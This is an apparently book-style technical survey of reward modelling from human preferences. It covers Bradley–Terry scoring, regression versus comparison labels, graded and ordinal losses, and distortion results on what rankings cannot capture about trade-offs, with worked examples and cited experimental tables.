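Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the likelihood of the labels, because the constant cancels out of every gap between scores, as it does in the derivation of DPO. For the three answers about 360, scores of 3, 2 and −2 fit the comparisons as well as 103, 102 and 98. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the labels leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. The network's scores still imply some value for each constant, because the same weights produce all of them.

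Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that a reward model they trained on comparisons at Nvidia gave benchmark answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to discard every answer below a fixed score. Regression models can be used for both, because they are trained on ratings with a fixed meaning. On Nvidia's scale from 0 to 4, for example, a 4 means perfectly helpful whatever the prompt. Comparisons leave undetermined a constant that could be added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, but this does not affect training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score.

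### One label per pair

Bradley–Terry turns choice frequencies into scores, and in some settings those frequencies can be measured. Sun and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena had compared 130 models in 1.7 million votes, so each model had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each answer appears in only one comparison, with one label. The label "A is better than B" could come from a preference that 60% of annotators share or one that 99% share. If the two answers had independent scores, the likelihood of that label would keep rising as the gap between the scores grew towards infinity.

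A neural network avoids this in part because it computes scores from features of the text instead of keeping a separate score for each answer. Answers with similar features get similar scores, so labels on similar pairs work like repeated labels on one pair. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs, each with a concise correct answer and a padded correct one, and choose the concise answer in 70 of them. A network that treats these pairs alike fits the labels best with a score gap of $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85, even though annotators judged each pair only once.

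Sun and colleagues proved that this can work. As comparisons accumulate, the differences between the network's scores approach the true differences if four conditions hold. The network's numerical representation of the text must capture everything the true score depends on, the true score must vary smoothly with that representation, few comparisons can have near-certain outcomes, and training must come close to the best possible fit. Smoothness is a demanding condition in mathematics, because the correct and wrong answers about 360 differ by a few characters but need very different scores.

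A large network can also memorise individual pairs, which again lets the gap between their two rewards grow without limit. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one pass through the data, while they trained their regression models for two passes.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Bradley–Terry does not require the two answers to share a prompt. If annotators also compared an answer about 360 with an answer to a geometry problem, the labels would constrain the difference between the two prompts' constants.

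Sun and colleagues recommend such cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they are easier to label correctly. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, an annotator who labels 67% of random pairs correctly would label 84% correctly if the variance in quality were ten times as large. Answers to different prompts vary more in quality on average, so random pairs tend to be further apart.

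The experiments used six small language models and 40,000 labelled pairs per run, with each reward model picking the best of 500 answers. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, and it faded when they were the best and the worst. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs were nearly as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones.

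However, an existing reward model with added noise, rather than people, labelled the pairs, and reward models also graded the results. A reward model can compare any two answers by their scores. A person who has to say whether a correct sum is better than a promising but incomplete proof must first decide what "better" means, and may favour the answer to the easier question. People agreed well when they compared captions of different images, but those pairs were easy.

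The same experiments included a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry, an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. The classifier did better when many labels were wrong, and Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% were. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so it doesn't need Bradley–Terry's calibrated probabilities. The right order is enough for picking the best of 500 answers, but in general reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

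### The same answers, rated and compared

A fair test of the two methods needs answers that people have both rated and compared. Wang and colleagues collected such data. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

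Agreement on the comparisons was moderate at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these were still more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. The helpfulness ratings, which were also filtered, had a kappa of 0.791. Keeping the labels that agree is bound to raise agreement, so these figures do not show that people compare more reliably than they rate. The filtering did help the reward model. Without the first two steps, one version's accuracy on a benchmark fell from 93.7% to 92.3%.

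Ratings and comparisons mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point rating scale is too coarse to record such differences. But some of this consistency may come from annotators following a guideline to prefer the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied.

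The team started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained reward models on each kind of label, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Its reasoning section pairs correct and incorrect solutions to math and coding problems. The margin and scaled variants in the table also use the strength of each preference.

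| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
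| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry scored about the same on RewardBench. Plain Bradley–Terry scored lower on safety and hard chat but beat regression on reasoning, 97.9 to 95.8. Differences this small are weak evidence, because for each method the team saved several versions during training and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench.

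The best results came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. The team reached the final 94.1 by pushing the network's weights further in the direction that the second stage had moved them. Reversing the order of training gave only 92.2. When the team derived the comparisons from the ratings, the second stage reached 92.9, no better than regression alone. The direct comparisons therefore seem to have contained information that the ratings lacked, which fits the 45.5% figure.

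Wang and colleagues also used the best reward model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The policy's score on ArenaHard rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its accuracy on a coding benchmark rose from 80.5% to 83.5%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 91.6% to 90.9%, even though the reward model ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones 98% of the time. The training prompts were general requests, not ones meant to teach mathematics.

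### Forty smaller models

Regression looked much stronger in a later study with smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used Nvidia's data to train 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, each once with regression and once with plain Bradley–Terry. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, often by more than ten points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, reached 83.2 with regression and 68.7 with Bradley–Terry. On the reasoning part alone, regression scored higher for 31 of the 40.

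Some of this lead has other causes. The regression models predicted all five ratings, and the team combined these using the weights that best reproduced a held-out set of comparisons, so the regression method used both kinds of label. It also had more data, since about 20,000 answers had ratings but only about 14,000 had comparisons after filtering. The Bradley–Terry runs were also unstable and prone to overfitting, and several models scored below 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

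Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the underlying model gets stronger, which would reconcile their results with the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their own figures are mixed. The gap was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, two of the strongest models, but 28 for Falcon3-10B, the largest. Regression looks like the safer choice for a small network and a few thousand labels, but the evidence does not show which is better for a large network.

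### Labels that include "slightly" and "much"

Impossibility theorems limit what any method can recover from order alone, which is one reason to ask annotators how much better an answer is. Nvidia's guidelines reserved "slightly better" for answers that do not differ in correctness, and called for "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not. The short answer about 360 would be slightly better than the self-checking one and much better than the wrong one, but plain Bradley–Terry would treat both preferences the same.

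Two simple changes to the loss preserve it. Write $\Delta$ for the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, is $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, so a stronger preference demands a wider gap. The scaled loss of Wang and colleagues is $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which has the same effect as repeating each "much better" pair three times. They worked out the losses for several cases:

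| Gap predicted by the model | Annotators' label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model ranks the two responses correctly but predicts too small a gap between them, and the margin loss penalises this heavily. Wang and colleagues suspect that this penalty can push the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss gives the largest penalty to the last row, where the model has reversed an obvious preference.

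Neither loss uses the labels to estimate how wide a gap "much better" stands for. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 pairs of concise and padded answers, the 70 votes for concise answers all said "much better" and the 30 votes for padded ones said "slightly better". Under the scaled loss, the two groups of votes have total weights of 210 and 30, and the best gap rises from 0.85 to $\log 7$, about 1.95. That number depends on the choice of 1, 2 and 3 as weights. A third method, soft labels, trains the model towards a fixed probability for each grade, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The developer again determines the gaps, here about 2.9 and 0.6, by choosing these probabilities.

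### Learning where the grades begin

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model computes the score gap as before. A set of thresholds cuts the number line into segments, one for each grade, and the annotator's label is the segment in which the gap lands after some logistic noise. If a grade's segment runs from $\zeta_a$ to $\zeta_b$, its probability is

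$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_b - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_a - \Delta)$$

Suppose the thresholds lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the gap between the two scores is 2. The model then gives a probability of 27% to "much better", 35% to "better", 20% to "slightly better", 11% to a tie, and about 8% to annotators preferring the other answer. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network. It needs a penalty on large thresholds, because once the model has placed every training example in the right segment, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still has no effect, since the formula contains only the difference between two scores.

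The team compared this method with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with mirrored thresholds had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, a modest advantage. On RewardBench's reasoning part, it beat all three other losses in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset. On the mathematics part of the other benchmark, RM-Bench, no method got above 59.2%, where guessing would get 50%, so none of the losses produced a model that could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones.

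These experiments also make regression's earlier win look less decisive. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Nvidia's data, the margin loss reached 80.2 on RewardBench, while Ahrabian and colleagues got 68.7 from plain Bradley–Terry with a model of the same family and size. Their training set-up probably explains part of the difference.

Ordinal regression was clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. A model trained with the margin loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, scored 16.1% and 48.7%. Ordinal regression was also robust to annotators whose scale is off by one grade. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training label by one grade, accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, because the thresholds moved to compensate.

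They also report that the model's mistakes became much smaller. When plain Bradley–Terry ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 for ordinal regression. This could matter a good deal, because a policy trained on confident mistakes would quickly learn the wrong thing. But the two models need not use the same units, and the penalty on thresholds tends to keep the ordinal model's scores small, so part of the improvement may be only a change of scale.

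### A probability for every rating

A reward model can also output grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to read one answer and rate it from 1 to 9. The probability of each rating comes from the probability that the model assigns to that digit as its next token. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. If the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for ratings 6, 7 and 8, and the rejected one is equally likely to be a 5 or a 7, that chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Training on preference pairs raises the chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. After training, each answer's score is its average rating, which would be 7.1 and 6.0 with the probabilities in this example.

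Unlike a single number, a wide or two-peaked distribution can show that the model is unsure or that annotators disagree. With a 32-billion-parameter model and the same data, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

Preference pairs determine only which answer scores higher, so keeping scores between 1 and 9 does not by itself make a 7 mean "good". The method therefore adds a coarse label to each answer where one is available, and training steers good answers towards 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. This improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points at all four model sizes on a benchmark built from tasks with checkable answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 73.2% to 76.8%, while its RewardBench score fell from 91.3 to 88.9. The results probably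 differ because the coarse labels came mostly from an AI system and were more reliable where a known answer existed. Reasoning tasks thus offer an easy way to give preference-based scores a fixed meaning.

### Inferring strength from agreement and response time

Asking for grades takes extra effort, and people may not judge the strength of their preferences well. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to infer strength from information that may already be in the dataset. For example, people tend to choose faster when the choice is obvious, and annotators tend to agree when one answer is clearly better.

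Such signals are hard to use as numbers. A quick annotator may spend less time on a close call than a slow one spends on an easy choice. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator, and uses only their order. The model learns to give larger score gaps to comparisons that rank higher. For two comparisons with gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the first of them stronger, the probability of the observed ranking is

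$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison that has a gap of zero and is always ranked last, and this pushes the real gaps to be positive. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+1) = \sigma(\Delta)$, which is the standard Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with ones that don't.

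In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences between language model answers in which four people judged each pair. They ran the training 30 times for each signal and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

Real response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators were also recording the strength of each preference, judging separate qualities and writing justifications, which may have hidden any link between time and strength. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). Agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and with this signal ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry using about 30% fewer pairs. On held-out pairs from MultiPref, even random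 strength rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Only the RewardBench 2 result is therefore good evidence that the strength information helped.

Agreement among annotators measures how often people choose one option in a pair over the other, which a single label cannot do. It is expensive to collect because four people have to judge every pair, and the same budget would pay for single labels on four times as many pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare these two ways of spending the budget.

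## What rankings leave out when improvements must be traded off

A developer could have a correct label for every pair of answers to every prompt and still not know which of two models is better. This happens when each model gives better answers on some prompts. The developer then has to weigh gains against losses, but comparisons show only which answer is better, not by how much.

### Two developers who agree on every comparison

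Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this with two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the safe dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday greeting. Model 1 gets the dose right. Model 2 gets it wrong but writes a better greeting. Two developers agree on both comparisons but value the improvements differently:

| | Value of the correct dose | Value of the better greeting | Preferred model |
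|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a health service | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer of a greeting-card service | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

The two developers would label every pair of answers identically, so a training algorithm would receive the same data from both and return the same model, which would be wrong for one of them. More labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too. The argument applies to RLHF, DPO and every other method that uses only the order of answers, even if annotators make no mistakes.

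Whitfill and Slocum also work out which features of a reward function matter for choosing between models. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, they amount to comparing total rewards over all prompts. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ then imply the same preferences exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The term $b(x)$, the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined, can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm here because every model has to answer every prompt. The multiplier $a$, however, must be the same for all prompts. Noiseless comparisons allow a different multiplier for each prompt, so the values 100 and 1 in the table can become 1 and 5.

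None of this would matter if training could find the best answer to every prompt at once. To look for trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of these increases may reflect noisy labels or imperfect learning rather than a real conflict between prompts. Either way, the algorithm had no information about which examples mattered most.

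### Three strategies on three problems

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply the idea to reasoning. In their example, a model cannot tell three problems apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. With one choice of numbers, the strategies earn:

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total utility | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
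| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Each strategy gets 2 rank points for coming first on a problem, 1 for second and 0 for last, a voting rule called the Borda count. A gets the most points, although C has a higher total reward. C is never the best but always comes close, while A fails completely on problem 3.

Counting the rankings differently would not help. If C earned only 0.1 on each problem, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be the right choice, with a total of 2 against C's 0.3.

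Developers don't count rank points, but fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model has much the same effect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case of unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\text{win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

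where $z$ is a randomly drawn rival answer. The left side is the Borda count on a different scale. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher win rate always gets a higher score. If we pool the comparisons from the three problems, A wins two thirds of its comparisons, C half and B one third, and the fitted scores are 0.47, 0 and −0.47.

A reward model that can tell the problems apart has a similar difficulty. It can learn that A beats C on problem 1 and loses to C on problem 3, but noiseless labels don't determine the size of either gap. If the model spaces the three strategies equally on every problem, adding up its scores puts them in the same order as adding up rank points.

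Under the Borda count, a second place earns one point whether the answer nearly matched the best or barely beat the worst. The method is still known for favouring compromises, because consistent second places earn points. C would do even worse if only first places counted.

The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose we add two slightly worse copies of C, which rank just behind it on every problem. With five strategies, a first place earns 4 points and a second place 3, so A gets 8 points and C gets 9. C now wins, although no one's opinion of A or C has changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the learned rewards can depend on how often each version was sampled. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but it requires a way to measure similarity.

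### How much utility training can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi extend the example to a general model of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, which they call circuits. The model turns each problem into an internal representation, which determines the probability of using each strategy. Post-training can change these probabilities but cannot add strategies.

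They chose this model because several studies suggest that post-training mostly reinforces abilities a language model already has. For example, reinforcement learning can work with a single training problem, and base models already show some reasoning behaviours. Their model doesn't cover training that teaches a language model a new strategy.

They measure the loss by its *distortion*, the best achievable utility divided by the utility obtained when only rankings are known. In the example above, it is 2.6 divided by 2, or 1.3. Their main theorem says that for any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which

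$$\text{distortion} \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \sqrt{m}$$

provided there are far more problems than strategies or representations. The theorem holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons that the developer can request during training.

The proof constructs a hard case. With 100 strategies, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the problems into ten groups that the model cannot separate, so that every representation contains nearly equal shares of each group. Problems in each group rank a different strategy first.
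2. Let the algorithm train on these rankings. For any representation, the trained model must use at least one of the ten favoured strategies no more than 10% of the time.
3. Make that neglected strategy worth almost 1 on the problems that rank it first. On the other problems, make every strategy worth about 0.01. The rankings stay the same, so the algorithm would have produced the same model.

The trained model uses the valuable strategy at most a tenth of the time on a tenth of the problems, which earns it 0.01 on average. The other problems add 0.009, for a total of 0.019. A model that always used the valuable strategy would earn 0.109, nearly six times as much.

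The theorem describes a worst case, with utilities chosen to defeat a particular algorithm, and doesn't show that ordinary tasks are like this. It also gives no number for a real language model, because nobody knows how many strategies such a model has or how large the constant is.

The condition about the number of problems is essential. For $n$ problems and $k$ representations, the full bound is proportional to the smaller of

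$$\sqrt{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{\sqrt{n\,(\log|\Phi| + k)} + k}$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the number of ways that training could assign problems to representations. If every problem has its own representation, then $k = n$, the second expression is below one half, and the bound no longer implies any loss. Such a model could simply use the top-ranked strategy on each problem, which requires no information about the size of the gaps. In the example, it would use A on the first two problems and B on the third, and earn 3 in total.

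Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider this unrealistic because even small variations of a problem count as different problems. But the model in the example would need to recognise only problem 3. The better a model can match its strategy to the problem, the less it loses by training on rankings.

### Disagreement between people

The same difficulty arises when people, rather than problems, have different rankings. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who each give one comparison between answers to the same prompt. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley–Terry:

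$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(c\,[u(y_1) - u(y_2)]\big)$$

A larger $c$ means that users choose the answer they value more with greater reliability.

Suppose that $c = 5$ and that 20% of users value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority chooses the alternative only 62% of the time. The special answer therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. No algorithm can identify the special answer from these results, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

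Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-c}}{1 - e^{-c}}$$

This is 1.08 for $c = 1$, 2.5 for $c = 5$ and 10 for $c = 20$. The possible loss increases as users become more reliable, because their choices then depend less on how strongly they prefer one answer.

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $c$ for large $c$, roughly twice the minimum, and at most of order $c^2$. If the policy must stay close to the reference, distortion can grow exponentially with $c$. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later traced this growth to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference policy writes, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. When the two match, a version of RLHF with clipped rewards achieves the best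 possible distortion up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the most extreme losses by collecting comparisons on the model's own answers.

Treating groups of users separately can also help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that adapts the policy to groups the developer specifies in advance. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, where 1 means no loss, compared with 1.28 for a method that served everyone the same mixture. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the policy is free to choose.

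This kind of distortion matters less for mathematics problems, because people usually agree that a correct solution is better than a wrong one. However, the loss that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi describe can occur even when all annotators agree.

### Reading strength from inconsistent choices

The main reply to these results is that real annotators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency is informative. If people choose one answer over its alternative 52% of the time, and another answer over its alternative 90% of the time, the second preference is probably stronger. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin proved that such choices can be enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

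One method supplies estimated rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For each attempt that needs a reward, the method checks whether the reward functions that fit the data so far give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value. Otherwise, people compare the attempt many times with a fixed reference attempt, and the method converts the share of comparisons the attempt wins into a difference in reward. The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards.

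In the example with three strategies, suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the utilities as scores. They then prefer A to C 52.5% of the time on each of the first two problems, and C to A 69% of the time on the third. These percentages correspond to utility gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so C now comes out ahead overall. About 140 comparisons of A with C on each problem would put C's overall lead two standard errors above zero.

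This works only if the developer knows the function that turns a reward gap into a choice probability, and the function's slope is at least some $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of gaps. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that without these conditions, the best policy can be impossible to determine. Their bound on the number of human comparisons grows with $1/\alpha^2$. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope is 0.25 when two answers have equal rewards but only about 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so allowing gaps up to 6 makes the bound about 10,000 times larger.

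Many reasoning comparisons fall in the flat part of the Bradley–Terry curve, where a larger difference in quality barely changes how often annotators choose the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the corrected answer nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two corrections as about equally valuable.

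Pooling choices from different people can also make it impossible to identify the best answer. This happens in the example from Gölz and colleagues, even though every choice contains Bradley–Terry noise. Many repeated choices by the same person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues explain that choices averaged over people generally do not reveal utilities in this way, unless choice probabilities increase linearly with the utility gap.

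The form of the noise matters too. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider annotators whose choices depend on the ratio of two utilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u(y_1)}{u(y_1) + u(y_2)}$$

Suppose annotators choose between two strategies with probabilities proportional to their rewards. This is a Bradley–Terry model that uses the rewards themselves as scores instead of the usual exponentials of the rewards. If strategy D earns 0.9 on one problem and E earns 0.1, annotators prefer D 90% of the time. If D earns 0.001 on another problem and E earns 0.009, they prefer E 90% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, the preferences are tied, but D's total reward is 0.901 and E's is 0.109.

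Under this model, multiplying all the utilities on one problem by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the comparisons contain no information about how much the problem matters. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that distortion can then grow in proportion to $m$, faster than the $\sqrt{m}$ in their theorem for noiseless comparisons. The bound is larger despite the extra information because the utilities on each problem no longer have to add up to 1, so some problems can matter far more than others.

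A developer cannot tell from comparisons within a prompt which version is right, because the linear version is the usual one with $\log u$ in place of the reward, and both fit the data equally well. Choosing between them requires an outside measure of how much an improvement is worth. That measure already exists if every problem counts equally and a solution is either right or wrong, but a research report has no such natural scale.

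### Adding ties or a few scores

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest asking annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with A, B and C, suppose annotators ignore any difference below 0.3. A and C then tie for first place on problems 1 and 2, and B and C tie for first on problem 3. If tied strategies share their rank points, C gets 4.5, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so C, the right strategy, now has the most points.

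A threshold helps when answers are either good or bad, with small differences within each class. It cannot distinguish a moderate improvement from a very large one, because both exceed it. Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" keep more of the difference, but a developer can add up the gains only if each grade represents the same amount of improvement on every prompt.

Another remedy is to collect a few scores alongside the rankings. In the example, if annotators already know that the best strategy on each problem earns 1 and the worst earns 0, they only have to score C, and three scores are enough to make the choice.

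When there are many strategies, a developer can save effort by using the ranking to choose which ones to score. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) describes such a method for elections, in which voters rank the candidates and answer a few questions about how much they value them. Each voter first gives a value for their top-ranked candidate. The method then binary-searches the ranking to find where the value falls below half of the top value, then a quarter, and so on. Each search takes about $\log m$ questions for $m$ candidates, and about $\log m$ thresholds are enough to keep distortion below a fixed constant, so each voter answers on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions.

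Zhao, Dai and Awasthi apply this result to training by treating problems as voters, so scores are counted per problem. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, 1,000 strategies would need about 100 scores per problem. With 16 strategies the formula gives 16, so annotators might as well score every strategy. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, reports that one question per voter is not enough to make distortion grow more slowly than the number of candidates.

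These guarantees assume accurate answers. Human scores are noisy and raters use scales differently, so a developer may need more scores in practice than in theory.

Annotators can also reveal more without giving scores. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person or a choice of the best of three answers are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) learns rewards from each choice and the time it took. It uses a loss that prevents small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned rewards.

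### Do annotators penalise backtracking?

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that careful reasoning is a compromise strategy like C. A model that often backtracks, stopping to question or revise an earlier step, wastes time on easy problems but recovers from more mistakes on hard ones. If annotators prefer direct solutions whenever both are correct, careful reasoning may lose most comparisons even though it solves more problems. This is why the self-checking answer in the divisors of 360 example loses to the short one, although a verifier gives both a 1.

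The argument depends on models being unable to limit backtracking to places where it helps. The team used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify instances of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to ten problems. The vast majority of instances served no purpose; for example, some were attempts to fix steps that were already correct. This is consistent with a general habit of caution, although ten problems are a small sample.

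They also tested whether a reasoning model copes better with errors in its own work. While two 7-billion-parameter models solved 25 problems, they inserted the word "not" every 100 tokens. Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for the ordinary model and stayed at 56% for the reasoning model. When they instead deleted five characters every 100 tokens, accuracy fell to 24% for the ordinary model and 48% for the reasoning model. So reasoning training seems to make a model more robust, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

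For the main test, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi used 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a broader benchmark (the appendix gives the number as 50 from each). They sampled ten responses per question from Gemini 2.0 Flash and discarded the wrong ones. They then paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and asked a language model to choose between them.

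The annotator received either detailed instructions like those used for InstructGPT or a brief request to pick the better response. The original test paired the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking one. A second version used the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length. A third used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the annotator instead of Gemini 2.0 Pro. The table shows how often the annotator preferred the direct answer.

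| Test | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Detailed | 52% | 78% |
| Original | Brief | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest answers | Detailed | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest answers | Brief | 70% | 78% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | Detailed | 74% | 72% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | Brief | 78% | 78% |

The annotators preferred direct answers in every version, most clearly on MATH. But with at most 50 pairs per dataset, the 52% and 56% results could easily be due to chance. The shortest backtracking answer may still be longer than the shortest direct one, so the second version does not fully remove the effect of length.

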